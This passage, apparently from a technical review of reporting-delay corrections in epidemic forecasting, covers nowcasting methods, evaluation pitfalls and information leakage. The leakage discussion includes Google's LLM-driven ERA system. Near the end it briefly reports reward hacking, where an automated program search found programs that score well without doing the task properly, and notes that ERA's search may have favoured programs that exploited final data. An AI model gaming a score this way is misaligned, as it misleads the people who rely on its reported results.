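A delay correction reduces the error in recent counts but not the error from later changes in the epidemic. Suppose the final count for week 7 of the example disease is 210, and cases typically rise or fall by about 20 each week. Even with perfect data, a forecaster who expects no change would be wrong by about 20 cases one week ahead and 40 cases four weeks ahead. Any error in the newest count adds to this. The table combines both sources of error, in cases.

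| Newest count | Error in that count | Error one week ahead | Error four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published (84) | 126 | 128 | 132 |
| Rescaled | 18 | 27 | 44 |
| Corrected twice as accurately | 9 | 22 | 41 |
| Final count known | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Rescaling cuts the one-week forecast error by almost four-fifths. Halving the remaining error in the nowcast cuts the one-week error by about another fifth, but the four-week error by only 7%. A more accurate nowcast helps more when the forecaster projects the latest growth rate, because an error in the newest count then grows with each week ahead. But in general, making some reasonable correction matters far more than finding the best one, particularly for forecasts several weeks ahead.

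The German results fit this pattern. In *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*, Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026) forecast hospital admissions for severe acute respiratory infections one to four weeks ahead, from November 2023 to September 2024. The data come from about 70 German hospitals, whose first reports contain roughly 75% of the final count. They corrected the newest weeks with a chain-ladder nowcast and passed the results to three forecasting models: a seasonal time series model, a boosted-tree model and a neural network.

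They then compared the forecasts with two alternatives, one that discarded the newest data point and one that used data free of delays, which no forecaster could have had at the time. Including the nowcast gave better forecasts than discarding the newest point. These forecasts were only slightly worse than those made with delay-free data, so a more refined nowcast could not have helped much. An average of the three models gave the best forecasts overall. However, the test was retrospective and covered a single season with mild delays. All the models forecast an unusual double peak poorly, and no correction of past counts could have predicted it.

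For flu-like illness in the United States, where first reports are even more complete, Brooks and colleagues had also found that simulated revisions barely changed forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

### How few studies score later forecasts

Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle name only four earlier studies that examined ways of handling late reports in forecasts. Two scored point forecasts and two scored probabilistic forecasts. A few other studies, including work by Brooks and colleagues, combined forecasts with estimates from faster data sources.

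One of the single-number studies, *Reporting delays* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), addresses a slightly different problem. It uses counts of new infections, recoveries and deaths by date of report from the first COVID-19 wave in eight regions. In such data, delays shift and spread out the whole curve instead of lowering its end. In Spain, reported new deaths peaked on 1 April 2020, but the reported number of infectious people peaked 22 days later. The two should peak at about the same time if a constant fraction of infectious people die each day.

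Ma and colleagues searched for the delays that, once removed, made the three series match this assumption as closely as possible, then fitted a compartmental model to the corrected series. Removing the delays lowered the forecast error by up to 50%, though the typical gain was smaller. The forecasting model makes the same assumption of constant rates as the correction, so the corrected data may have suited it better than they would suit other models.

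### Dengue and flu-like illness

Beesley and colleagues' comparison of forecasts is still the most detailed. They tested 13 ways of handling late reports on dengue in Puerto Rico and flu-like illness in the United States. One used the published counts unchanged, and three excluded the last week, two weeks or three weeks of data. The other nine paired each of three corrections (rescaling, the mean offset and imputation) with each of three estimates of the reported share (the pooled ratio, the regression and the local estimator).

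For each week, the study rebuilt the data a forecaster would have had, refitted the forecasting model and predicted the final count for that week and for one and four weeks ahead. This gave 900 forecast dates for dengue and 245 for national flu-like illness. The study did this with both ARMA, which looked back two weeks, and Inferno, which uses a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over smooth curves) to describe how cases change over time.

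With uncorrected data, the 95% intervals contained only 2–60% of the outcomes, depending on the disease, the model and how far ahead it forecast. Rescaling, the offset and imputation all raised coverage in every case, with similar or smaller errors. Exclusion improved coverage for dengue without increasing the error, but for national flu-like illness its errors were the same as or larger than those with uncorrected data. This difference makes sense because a first dengue report contains few of the eventual cases, so dropping it loses little information, while a first report of flu-like illness contains most of them.

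For dengue, imputation had much better coverage than rescaling. But Beesley and colleagues also counted how often each of seven methods had the lowest WIS for the one-week forecast, using the local estimator wherever a method needed a reported share. By that count, exclusion and rescaling did best for dengue. For national flu-like illness, the offset and imputation matched or beat the other methods.

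Coverage and rankings can favour different forecasters because a ranking ignores how much better one forecaster's score is than another's. Suppose two forecasters each give one 80% interval around the same median. The first interval extends 10 cases either side of the median, and the second extends 45. In six weeks out of ten the outcome is 5 cases from the median, and in the other four it is 40 cases away.

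| | Narrow interval | Wide interval |
|---|---|---|
| WIS in the six good weeks | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| WIS in the four bad weeks | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Weeks with the lower (better) score | 6 | 4 |
| Average WIS | 15.7 | 12.3 |
| Coverage | 60% | 100% |

The narrow forecast scores better in more weeks but has a worse average score and misses four outcomes in ten. Rescaling dengue counts probably behaves the same way. Its narrow intervals score very well when the estimate is right. When a first report of two cases leads to a badly wrong estimate, the penalty is large, but it counts as only one lost week in the ranking. A hospital that needs to avoid badly wrong forecasts should therefore prefer imputation, even though rescaling had the best score more often.

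Small differences in the rankings also mean little. If all seven methods were equally good, each would come first in about 14% of weeks. Beesley and colleagues calculate that, by chance alone, this share would range from 12% to 16% for dengue and from 10% to 18% for national flu-like illness. The real ranges are wider, because the calculation assumes that weeks are independent, whereas forecasts for neighbouring weeks tend to succeed or fail together.

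Uncorrected counts did relatively well for dengue when there were very few cases, and for flu-like illness just after the peak of seasons in which cases fell sharply. In both situations the true numbers were low or falling, so counts that were too low happened to push forecasts in the right direction. Uncorrected counts did even better in state-level flu data, where reporting sometimes changed sharply between seasons.

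### Combining the methods

Beesley and colleagues also pooled the forecasts from all 13 methods with equal weights. The pooled forecast covered outcomes at least as well as any single method for both models on national flu-like illness and for Inferno on dengue, with the clearest improvement for the current week. On dengue, its errors were similar to or smaller than those of the individual methods. On flu-like illness, they fell between those of exclusion and those of the three corrections.

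The pooled forecast has wide intervals because the researchers put random draws from every forecast into one collection and took its percentiles. Suppose one method gives a 95% interval from 80 to 120 and another gives 130 to 170. Pooling the draws gives an interval from about 83 to 167, which reflects the disagreement between the methods. The organisers of the German hub instead averaged the percentiles, which would give 105 to 145. That interval is no wider than the original two and leaves out most of each one.

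Averaging percentiles does little to correct overconfidence when the individual models are overconfident, though it reduces errors that go in different directions. Pooling draws widens forecasts, which helps when they are too narrow but not when they are already cautious. It also takes 13 times as many model runs, which is no problem for ARMA but can be one for a slow Bayesian model.

### New Zealand's 2025 season

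Forecasters in New Zealand did not correct for incomplete recent case counts at any point in the 2025 respiratory season. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes the 15 weekly reports they sent to health officials from June to October. One model estimated current trends in COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), and another forecast 28 days ahead. After the season, the forecasters compared their live estimates with estimates from the final data.

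The agency usually revised the latest week of COVID-19 case counts upwards a week later. In late July, the low initial counts made cases seem to fall faster than they did, at a time when the growth rate was briefly rising. Estimates of COVID-19 hospital admissions, by contrast, were higher than the final estimates in most weekly rounds. The early data included probable COVID-19 patients, but officials later decided that some of them were in hospital for other reasons. Officials also added other admissions late, and often revised the figure for a single day several times.

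A correction that assumes counts can only grow would have improved the case counts but made the admission counts less accurate. Rescaling with a reported share above 1 could have corrected the admission counts downward if the net revision was fairly regular, but Plank and colleagues did not know its size or frequency in advance.

Revisions did not obviously make the forecasts worse. The 95% intervals of the 28-day forecasts contained 99.5% of the daily case counts and 97.7% of the COVID-19 admissions, but they were too wide, which would have hidden errors caused by revisions. Plank and colleagues also scored the forecasts on log-transformed counts with the continuous ranked probability score, which resembles the WIS but uses the complete forecast distribution. The average score (lower is better) was 0.25 for COVID-19 cases and 0.39 for COVID-19 admissions. Influenza admissions scored 0.45,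 probably because there were so few patients, although their counts changed little after publication. The effect of revisions therefore can't be separated from that of small numbers using these scores, and the researchers did not repeat the forecasts with the final data to find out.

They could not have corrected the counts during the season because, for earlier years, they had only a single dataset, with no record of the figures the agency first released. The 15 versions they received in 2025 are their first data for estimating how much the counts change.

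## What can be done when past reporting is missing or a poor guide?

A reported share describes how quickly an agency's reports came in during an earlier period. The forecaster may have no record of that period, or the agency may have changed its procedures since then. Correcting the published count with the wrong share can make it less accurate.

### Overcorrection and undercorrection

Underestimating the share of cases reported so far produces a larger percentage error than overestimating it by the same factor. Suppose the final count for a week is 200 and the first report contains half of it, or 100 cases. A forecaster who assumes a share of 5%, because reports used to be slow, estimates 2,000 cases, which is ten times the final count and an error of 900%. If the first report instead contains only 5% of the cases, or 10, and the forecaster assumes a share of 50%, the estimate is 20 cases,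 which is a tenth of the final count and an error of 90%.

In general, if π is the true share and p the assumed one,

estimate / final count = π / p

An estimate that is too low can never be wrong by more than 100%, but one that is too high has no limit. Undercorrection also never does worse than leaving the count alone. If p lies between π and 1, the estimate moves towards the truth without passing it. Overcorrection does worse than nothing once the estimate overshoots by more than the published count falls short, which happens when

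p < π / (2 − π)

For week 7 of the example disease, where π is 0.4, this limit is 0.25. Assuming a share of 0.25 gives an estimate of 336 cases, which is 126 above the final count of 210, while the published count of 84 is 126 below it. For flu-like illness, where π might be 0.8, the limit is 0.67, so assuming 0.6 would give a worse estimate than leaving the count uncorrected. When the first report includes most cases, a correction can improve the count only a little, and the assumed share has to be nearly right to avoid making it worse.

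These comparisons measure errors in number of cases, so an estimate ten times too high counts as a larger error than one ten times too low. On a log scale, the two errors are equal. A hospital that prepares for 20 patients and receives 200 may even consider undercorrection the worse mistake.

### Four simulated reporting systems

Beesley and colleagues tested how much a wrong share matters. They smoothed the real dengue counts from Puerto Rico and added random variation to create 200 artificial versions of the record. For each of the first 100 versions, they used the ARMA model to forecast 50 weeks in 2009, using only the reports that would have arrived by the time of each forecast. This gave 5,000 forecasts for each method under each of four reporting patterns.

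| Pattern | Share of cases in the first report |
|---|---|
| Constant | 5% throughout |
| Varying by week | Rises from 5% to 100% by week 25 of each year, then falls back |
| Sudden improvement | 5% until 2008, 50% in 2009 |
| Sudden worsening | 50% until 2008, 5% in 2009 |

When reporting delays were constant, every correction worked. Coverage of the 95% intervals was below 10% with uncorrected counts and above 90% with corrected ones. Leaving out the newest weeks gave larger errors than correcting them, so even a first report that includes only one in 20 cases is useful if the forecaster knows that share.

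When the share varied within the year, a regression that allowed for the time of year did better than the pooled ratio. The improvement was modest given that the share changed twentyfold, perhaps partly because the regression's curve did not match the simulated pattern exactly. The local estimator, which uses only the most recent weeks, had better coverage than the regression but slightly larger errors. Exclusion had better coverage than rescaling, the offset or imputation, but its estimates for the current week were less accurate.

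Forecasts were worst when reporting suddenly improved. Shares from past seasons then made the estimates far too high, and coverage fell to 10–60% for all three corrections. With the local estimator, coverage of the one-week forecasts stayed near 95%. Exclusion also performed well because it doesn't use past reporting.

After the sudden worsening, shares from past seasons made the estimates too low, but the errors were still smaller than with uncorrected counts. The local estimator and exclusion again did much better. Beesley and colleagues conclude that underestimating the amount of missing data may be better than greatly overestimating it.

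These simulations suited the local estimator because reporting changed only once, at the start of the year, and the estimator looked back six weeks. From week 7 onwards, or for 44 of the 50 weeks, it used only data from the new system. If reporting changed every month or two, its six-week window would usually contain a mixture of old and new patterns, and the estimator would lose much of its advantage.

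### When real reporting changed

US state data on flu-like illness have the same problem on a smaller scale. Beesley and colleagues forecast the 2018–19 season in 49 states, leaving out Florida because it had no record of early reports. The other states' records went back only one or two seasons, and in some states reporting changed substantially from one season to the next.

Uncorrected counts gave the best one-week forecast at least 17% of the time, compared with the 14% expected if all seven methods were equally good. With the Inferno model, they were best 25% of the time, more often than any correction. This was partly because Inferno did particularly well with uncorrected data in weeks with very few cases. Imputation tended to do best on average, but the results differed between states.

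A past season can mislead forecasters. Vermont's counts for 2017–18 often shrank after publication, so a forecaster who relied on that season would expect later counts to shrink too. If the first count was 125% of the final count in one season but only 80% in the next, a forecaster with 80 of the eventual 100 cases would divide by 1.25 and estimate 64. This moves the estimate away from the final count, which is worse than correcting in the right direction by the wrong amount. The problem is much less visible in national totals because revisions in different states partly cancel out.

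The same thing happened to Delphi-RF, the regression method of Tang and colleagues, during the Omicron wave. Its errors for week-old figures were below 15% for most of the period from June 2021 to March 2022, but they rose between November and February, when infections reached record levels and reporting systems were under severe strain.

The method could not adapt quickly because its newest training data for insurance claims were at least 60 days old. A correction made on 1 January 2022 could use nothing later than 2 November 2021, when the wave was just beginning. The regression includes the size of recent revisions, but its coefficients were fitted under calmer conditions. For the COVID-19 share of claims, the newest figures were hardest to correct when the share was falling by at least a quarter each week. Most of those weeks were at the end of the Omicron wave. The Delta wave earlier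 in 2021 caused less trouble because reporting changed less.

A single irregular week can also make a delay model's estimates inaccurate. In the norovirus study by Mellor and colleagues, the first reports for the week ending 14 January 2024 were unusually low. The additive model and epinowcast both estimated too few cases, because low first reports normally mean few cases. The structural time series model was unaffected because it did not use the newest seven days of data, but its average score over the winter was worse than those of the other two models. Averaging the three models limited the error that week.

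Tang and colleagues suggest an alert system that looks for unusual revisions in the first week or two after publication. In the example disease, counts have always grown by a factor between 1.66 and 1.87 in the week after their first report. If the count for week 7 rose only from 84 to 110, a factor of 1.31, the forecaster would have reason to distrust the usual shares. The alert would still come a week after the first nowcast, but before most of the other evidence.

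### When the forecaster knows what changed

Staff who handle the data often know about a change in reporting before it shows up in the counts. Overton, Abbott and colleagues (2023) used such information in *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England*. On 30 June 2022, a change in test processing added a day to the time before results reached the national database. From early July, laboratories also stopped processing tests on Sundays, which delayed samples taken on Fridays and Saturdays by about another day.

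The team edited the old records to match the new procedures. They moved every earlier report date back by one day, or by two for Friday and Saturday samples, and estimated the delays for Fridays and Saturdays separately from the rest of the week. They could then fit the model to the older data as though the laboratories had always followed the new procedures.

When reporting is fast, one extra day of processing can make estimates far too low. Suppose 40% of cases normally arrive on the day of the sample, 70% by the next day and 90% by the day after. With the extra day, the share reported after one day falls from 70% to 40%. A forecaster who still divides the reported count by 0.7 estimates only 57% of the cases.

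The team also corrected for delays in entering the dates of first symptoms. The database recorded when each case was reported, but staff usually entered the symptom date later, by about two days on average. No past versions of the database existed to show exactly when staff entered each symptom date, so the team added two days to every report date.

The table compares the nowcasts with and without these edits. Bias runs from −1 (always too low) to 1 (always too high), and a lower interval score is better.

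| Cases counted by | Data | Coverage of 95% intervals | Bias | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of sample | Original | 91% | −0.14 | 3.77 |
| Date of sample | Edited | 94% | −0.06 | 3.67 |
| Date of first symptoms | Original | 96% | 0.14 | 1.41 |
| Date of first symptoms | Edited | 94% | 0.04 | 2.02 |

For sample dates, the edits improved all three measures. The overall gain looks small because the test ran from June to August, and the edits substantially improved the nowcasts mainly in early July. For symptom dates, the edits nearly eliminated the bias but made the interval score 43% worse. Overton and colleagues still preferred the edited data.

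Some changes can't be handled this way. As the outbreak grew, health teams stopped insisting on detailed questionnaires, and the proportion of cases with a recorded symptom date fell from over 90% to about 50%. The missing dates were permanently missing rather than delayed. The nowcasts were too high while the proportion was falling and too low after it had stabilised.

### When no record exists

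Many agencies overwrite old figures and keep no copies, so nobody can calculate how much earlier counts grew. The Pan American Health Organization publishes weekly dengue counts for 46 countries and territories this way. To build the missing record, Susong, Lim and colleagues (2026) downloaded the database every Monday from June 2022 to February 2023, and a program has saved it daily since June 2024. In *Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting*, they report that counts took an average of 13.9 weeks to settle, with large differences between countries.

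They then looked for features of a country that predict its delays. Their regression estimated the final count from the reported count, the lag and four other features:

- the country's category on an international index of disaster risk,
- the average travel time to health care,
- the proportion of dengue patients who die,
- how severe current cases are.

Its errors were only slightly larger than those of a regression that estimated each country's delays from its own record. Susong and colleagues suggest using these features to set a prior for the delays in countries with no record. Severe outbreaks slowed reporting more than large ones did, perhaps because severe cases take up more staff time.

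The test was easier than using the regression in a country with no reporting record. The researchers split the data at random, so when the regression predicted a given week, it had usually been fitted to other weeks from the same country. Leaving out whole countries would be a fairer test. Brazil also had 82% of all the cases, and without it the best combination of features no longer included the two that describe the current outbreak.

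The local estimator needs only a few recent vintages, so a forecaster could use it soon after starting to save them. But it works only if the agency revises its counts steadily. In about 7% of the countries, counts were still too low at the end of the observed season, and agencies corrected them only in the final data. With little change from week to week, the local estimator would put the share close to 1 and leave the counts almost unchanged.

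### Leaving out the newest weeks

Excluding the most recent weeks doesn't require an estimate of the share of cases reported so far, only a decision about how many weeks to drop. The model then has to predict further ahead from older data. In the example disease, dropping weeks 5 to 7 leaves final counts of 100, 120, 140 and 160. Continuing that rise gives 240 cases for week 8, which is much more plausible than the 50 or so predicted from the published counts. But the forecast would still be 240 if cases had started falling in week 6.

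To test when excluding recent counts helps, Beesley and colleagues simulated dengue seasons in which the first report contained from 5% to 100% of the final count. They dropped the latest one to five weeks of data and compared the resulting one-week forecasts with those from uncorrected data. Exclusion tended to do better when the first report contained less than about half of the cases. Above that level, losing the data harmed the forecasts more than the errors in the counts did.

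The threshold of one half probably doesn't apply to every disease. Suppose a forecaster expects next week's cases to equal the newest count used, and only the newest week is incomplete. Keeping that week introduces an error equal to the missing share, while excluding it introduces an error equal to the change in cases since the week before. If cases usually change by 10% a week, excluding the newest week is better when more than 10% of reports are missing. If they usually change by half, it is better only when more than half are missing. Excluding recent data therefore suits diseases whose case counts change slowly and are reported slowly.

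Excluding the most recent counts is also a poor choice when the share of cases reported so far is well known, as the simulations with constant delays showed. It is most useful when the first reports are very incomplete and the forecaster has no good estimate of that share. England's official norovirus reports already leave out the latest week because of the reporting delay.

### Filling the gap with other data

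If an agency has kept the final counts but not the early ones, a forecaster can use another signal that follows the disease and arrives faster. Web searches, social media posts and visits to Wikipedia pages are common choices. The forecaster uses past seasons to learn how the signal relates to the final count, then predicts the current week's count from the current signal. This prediction is called a proxy.

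Beesley and colleagues combine the proxy g_t with the published count in a method they call proxy shrinkage:

N̂_t(∞) = w_d · g_t + (1 − w_d) · N_t(d)

The weight w_d shrinks as the lag grows, because the published count becomes more reliable. Dividing the published count by this estimate gives a reported share, which the forecaster can use for rescaling, the offset or imputation.

They give (0.75/(d + 1))² as one possible weight. For the example disease, with a proxy that exactly predicts the final counts of 180, 200 and 210, this weight gives the following results.

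| Week | Published | Perfect proxy | Weight on proxy | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 162 | 180 | 0.06 | 163 |
| 6 | 140 | 200 | 0.14 | 148 |
| 7 | 84 | 210 | 0.56 | 155 |

The estimate for week 7 is only 155 because 44% of the weight is on the raw count of 84, which is known to be too low. The estimates are roughly level, although the proxy rises steadily. The method tends to undercorrect, which is safer than overcorrecting, but with data this incomplete it corrects far too little. If the first report had contained 80% of the cases (168), the estimate would have been 192, much closer to the full count.

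The weight comes from Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky (2019), *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*. They designed it for US flu-like illness, where the first published figure rarely changed by more than 25%. They also used it differently, to average each published figure with their own flu model's estimate. They used search data outside that average, to fill in the newest week, for which the government had not yet published anything.

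To predict that week, Osthus and colleagues started with 573 influenza-related Google searches and used lasso regression to select the useful ones, about 17 on average. The predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the final figures. The team then compared three versions of the same forecasting model in 1,375 situations covering the whole country, ten regions and five seasons. The first version had no estimate for the newest week, the second had the search-based estimate, and the third had the final figure. No real forecaster could have had that figure, so the third version shows the most that any nowcast could add.

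Forecast skill here is the typical probability that a forecast gave to the correct outcome or values close to it. It was 0.368 without search data, 0.402 with it and 0.442 with the true figure, so search data achieved a little under half of the possible gain. This gain was still worthwhile, since a difference of this size separated first place from seventh in a government forecasting contest with 30 models. Most of the gain was in forecasts for the next few weeks, and forecasts of the season's peak barely improved even with the true figure.

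Search data made the short-term forecasts worse in December and early January, when flu usually rises quickly and a good nowcast is most valuable. A proxy with a high correlation over a whole season can therefore still be misleading for several weeks.

Beesley and colleagues simulated proxies of different quality, using simpler weights of 1/(d + 1) and 0.5/(d + 1) instead of the squared ones. A proxy with a correlation of 0.8 improved the weighted interval score when the first report contained less than about 70% of the cases. A proxy with a correlation of 0.13 increased the average error, and it improved the weighted interval score only when the first report contained less than about 30%, where almost any information helps. Their rule of thumb is to use proxy shrinkage only if the first report contains less than half of the cases and the proxy's correlation with the final count is above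 0.5.

The simulated proxies had a fixed relationship with the number of cases, but real proxies often don't. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from searches, worked well at first and then greatly overestimated flu for several consecutive years. Beesley and colleagues did not test proxy shrinkage on their real dengue and flu data. Online symptom data made Mellor and colleagues' norovirus nowcasts worse, and they suggest that other winter infections may have distorted the data.

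A proxy also has to reach forecasters early enough to be useful. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* gives the example of a signal that runs two weeks ahead of cases but takes a week to arrive, leaving one week of warning. Revisions to a signal can reduce its value further.

### Trying several shares

A forecaster with neither a record nor a good proxy can run a sensitivity analysis, repeating the forecast with several plausible sets of shares. The table shows three sets for the example disease. The forecast for week 8 assumes that cases keep changing at last week's rate.

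| Assumed reporting | Shares at lags 0, 1 and 2 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 | Forecast for week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.6, 0.85, 0.95 | 171 | 165 | 140 | 119 |
| Medium | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 | 180 | 200 | 210 | 220 |
| Slow | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 202 | 280 | 420 | 630 |

The epidemic is shrinking under the first assumption and growing by half each week under the last. A range of 119 to 630 is too wide for planning hospital beds, but it shows how much the forecast depends on reporting speed.

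The forecaster can also work out which assumption would reverse the conclusion. Week 7 has 84 cases at lag 0 and week 6 has 140 at lag 1, so cases rose between the two weeks only if a count normally grows by a factor of more than 140/84, or 1.67, in the week after its first report. Even if nobody has kept the old figures, an official at the agency may know whether a first count usually grows by more than two-thirds in a week.

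Beesley and colleagues tested many combinations of true and assumed shares in their simulated dengue data to see how a wrong assumption affects coverage. Mistakes did little harm when both shares were fairly high, but even a small mistake greatly reduced coverage when the true share was below 10%. This is because the error in the estimate depends on the ratio between the two shares. Assuming 0.85 instead of 0.8 lowers the estimate by 6%, while assuming 0.10 instead of 0.05 halves it.

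A sensitivity analysis doesn't show which of its forecasts is most likely. If the forecaster can judge how plausible each set of shares is, they can use those judgements as a prior in a joint model such as NobBS, which then gives a single forecast with an interval. When there is little data, that interval depends heavily on the prior, so it is still worth running the model with more than one prior.

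## How can a correction be tested without using data from the future?

Forecasters usually test a correction by running it on past seasons. Most archives contain only final counts, but a forecaster at the time had only the first reports. A test that uses the final counts in their place therefore relies on information nobody had yet, which statisticians call information leakage.

Testing on finished data can favour the worse method because those data contain no shortfall to correct. For example, week 4 of the example disease has a final count of 160. In the finished data, the newest figure at the end of that week is also 160, so making no correction gives no error, while dividing by 0.4, the share of cases usually reported by then, gives 400. In live use, the newest figure was 65. The uncorrected estimate would have been 95 cases too low, and the rescaled estimate of 163 would have been only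 3 too high.

Few people would rescale a finished series by mistake, but many make the less obvious error of comparing forecasting models on final counts. The models that rely most on the newest count do best in this test because the newest count is always complete. In live use, the same models would follow every false decline that incomplete counts produce.

### Rebuilding the data as they stood

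A correction can be tested on past forecast dates by giving it the data vintage for each date, meaning the data as they stood that day. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) did this in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, which tested whether five extra signals, including insurance claims and symptom surveys, improved forecasts of COVID-19 cases in 306 US hospital regions. For each date from June to December 2020, they fitted the models to the data a public database had contained on that date.

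The vintages showed that the signals were revised very differently. Insurance claims arrived three to five days late and then grew fairly regularly, while survey results hardly ever changed. Case counts appeared within a day, but their revisions were frequent and unpredictable. Around Charlotte, North Carolina, the published case rate showed a spike until 19 October, when a major correction lowered it and changed all the earlier figures. The spike does not appear in the final data, but forecasters had to work with it in the days before the correction.

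McDonald and colleagues made one exception, for Google's search data. Google did not publish these data until September 2020, and for the rest of the year they were at least a week late. The team used the final figures with no delay, arguing that Google had no reason to revise them and could have published them faster. Search data were also the only signal that clearly helped when cases were rising. That result therefore shows how much prompt search data could have helped, which is more than they could have helped a forecaster in 2020.

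Future data can also leak into a test through the reported share. The share of 0.4 used for week 4 comes from the final counts of weeks 1 to 4, but three of those counts were still incomplete at the end of week 4. A forecaster using the pooled ratio then had only week 1's share of 0.38. Dividing the first report of 65 by that share would have given an estimate of 171 cases. Without future data, the error is 11 cases instead of 3.

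If nobody saved the vintages, a researcher can imitate them. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* cites a team that removed the latest four days of wastewater data to allow for processing time. Backfill is harder to imitate because the simulated first reports must vary from week to week as real ones do, and that variation is difficult to estimate without vintages. If the researcher instead multiplies every final count by 0.4, a correction that divides by 0.4 will recover the final counts exactly.

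### An 11% gain in *Nature*

A prominent case of leakage comes from Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system that writes scientific software. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A large language model writes a program for a task, and ERA runs and scores it. A search algorithm chooses which of the programs written so far the model should rewrite next.

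One task was to forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three. For each period of the 2024/25 season, ERA searched for the program with the best weighted interval score (WIS, lower is better) over the previous six weeks and used it to make the forecast. ERA was compared with the ensemble from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which combines forecasts from dozens of teams. ERA's average WIS was 25.9, 11% lower than the ensemble's 29.1.

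The six-week window kept each forecast separate from the weeks it had to predict. But all the counts came from data as they stood on 1 May 2025, whereas the hub's teams had used the figures available in each week of the season. Aygün and colleagues noted that they had ignored this difference but argued that the gain reflected better predictions. ERA's search may have made the problem worse, because programs that rely on the newest count score better on final data than they would live, so the search would tend to select them.

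During peer review, one referee asked for plots of the forecasts where ERA's gain was largest, to rule out luck. According to Nature's *Peer Review File* (2026), the referee later thought ERA's clearest advantage was its narrower intervals, which still usually contained the outcome. Leakage would also produce this advantage, because a model that starts from final counts can narrow its intervals without missing more outcomes.

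Bracher and Funk also noticed that, in the published plots, the ensemble's forecasts often did not line up with the final counts just before them, especially in Washington DC and Puerto Rico. This suggests that the teams had seen different counts. They also noted that one forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounted for 28% of the total gain, with an average WIS of 49 for ERA and 73 for the ensemble. Revisions are especially common around holidays.

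They then obtained the forecasts from the Google team and measured how much the newest count available for each forecast was later revised. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions in number of admissions, out of 1,430 in the test, accounted for 20% of the total gain. In those nine, ERA's average WIS was 88 and the ensemble's was 189. The table groups all the forecasts by the size of the revision as a percentage.

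| Later change in the newest count | Share of state-weeks | ERA's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

When the newest count hardly changed, both sets of forecasts started from almost the same value and did equally well. When it changed by more than a quarter, ERA's score was 31% better. The pattern was similar when changes were grouped by number of admissions instead of percentage. ERA had no advantage when the count changed by at most one admission, and its score was 19% better when the count changed by more than 25.

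Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the whole gain. The first row is good evidence for this, but the middle rows are less decisive. Without the most heavily revised group, ERA's score was still 7% better than the ensemble's. Leakage could explain this too, since smaller revisions would also have helped ERA. But weeks with small revisions may have been calmer and easier to forecast, which would make it harder for any model to outperform the others. Rerunning ERA on vintages would separate the two explanations, but Bracher and Funk rescored the existing forecasts instead. They also point out that matching the ensemble is still impressive.

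Other researchers can use the same check on their own results, but they need to know which data the model received. A model that corrects well for revisions should gain most where revisions were large, even when it is tested on vintages. Larger gains there are a warning sign only if the model had access to final counts.

Aygün and colleagues also report that 14 of their strategies beat the ensemble. These included hybrids of existing models and ideas suggested by other AI tools. That comparison used the same data and covered only three forecast dates, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison over the full season.

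### The live test in 2025/26

Google then submitted forecasts to the CDC's hubs during the season, before later revisions existed, so this kind of leakage was impossible. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, tested a revised system that combined several machine-written models into an ensemble. It forecast influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) during the 2025/26 season. Its forecasts consistently matched or beat those of the CDC ensembles, even for RSV, for which it had little past data to learn from.

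CDC (2026) lists Google's ensemble among the submitted flu forecasts. Bracher and Funk write that the system topped the leader board for all three diseases. But Google Research (2026) reported in April that its forecasts were at or near the top of the public leader boards for flu and COVID-19, and that its own analysis showed similarly strong results for RSV, which had no public leader board. Nicholas Reich, who runs the two public leader boards, was a consultant on the project and is one of Martinson's co-authors.

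The live results show that the revised system can forecast well from incomplete data. They do not validate the 11% gain for 2024/25, because the earlier system chose one program at a time instead of combining several. Bracher and Funk note that the ranking of forecasters can change a lot from season to season. Readers also cannot tell from a model's rank whether it corrected the newest counts, gave them less weight or had intervals wide enough to cover the errors.

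The leaderboards that Google Research describes calculate the WIS on log-transformed counts, which reduces the influence of large states, whereas the 2024/25 comparison used untransformed admission counts. In tests on past data, Martinson and colleagues also found that optimising an error measure on a log scale prevented reward hacking, in which a search finds programs that score well without doing the task properly.

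Bracher and Funk recommend live testing wherever possible. But a live test takes a whole season, and the forecaster cannot go back and try a different maximum delay. Changing the method halfway through makes the results harder to interpret. Developing a correction therefore still requires tests on vintages, and a live season can then confirm the result.

### Which count should be treated as final?

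A test also needs a final count to compare the estimates with, and choosing a different date for that count can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose one method estimates 147 cases for week 7 of the example disease and another estimates 210. If the usual reporting pattern holds, the published count will be 147 after one week and 210 after three. The second estimate would then be 43% too high when scored after one week, and the first would be 30% too low when scored after three.

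Waiting longer gives a more complete count, but a method that learns from completed weeks then has to rely on older reporting. After a long wait, the count also includes corrections that no method could have predicted, such as Bremen's deletion of apparently faulty records.

Johnson and colleagues used a fixed maximum delay of 40 days for the German hospital data. In their package, the user sets the maximum delay according to when the counts are expected to stabilise. Tang and colleagues set a separate target for each data source, the lag by which about 90% of reports have arrived, with a limit of 60 days. Most reports of German admissions arrived within two weeks, so the 90% rule would probably have given a target well short of 40 days. Both rules leave out reports that arrive after the cutoff, so a health agency that wants the eventual count would consistently get an underestimate, even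 from a method with perfect scores.

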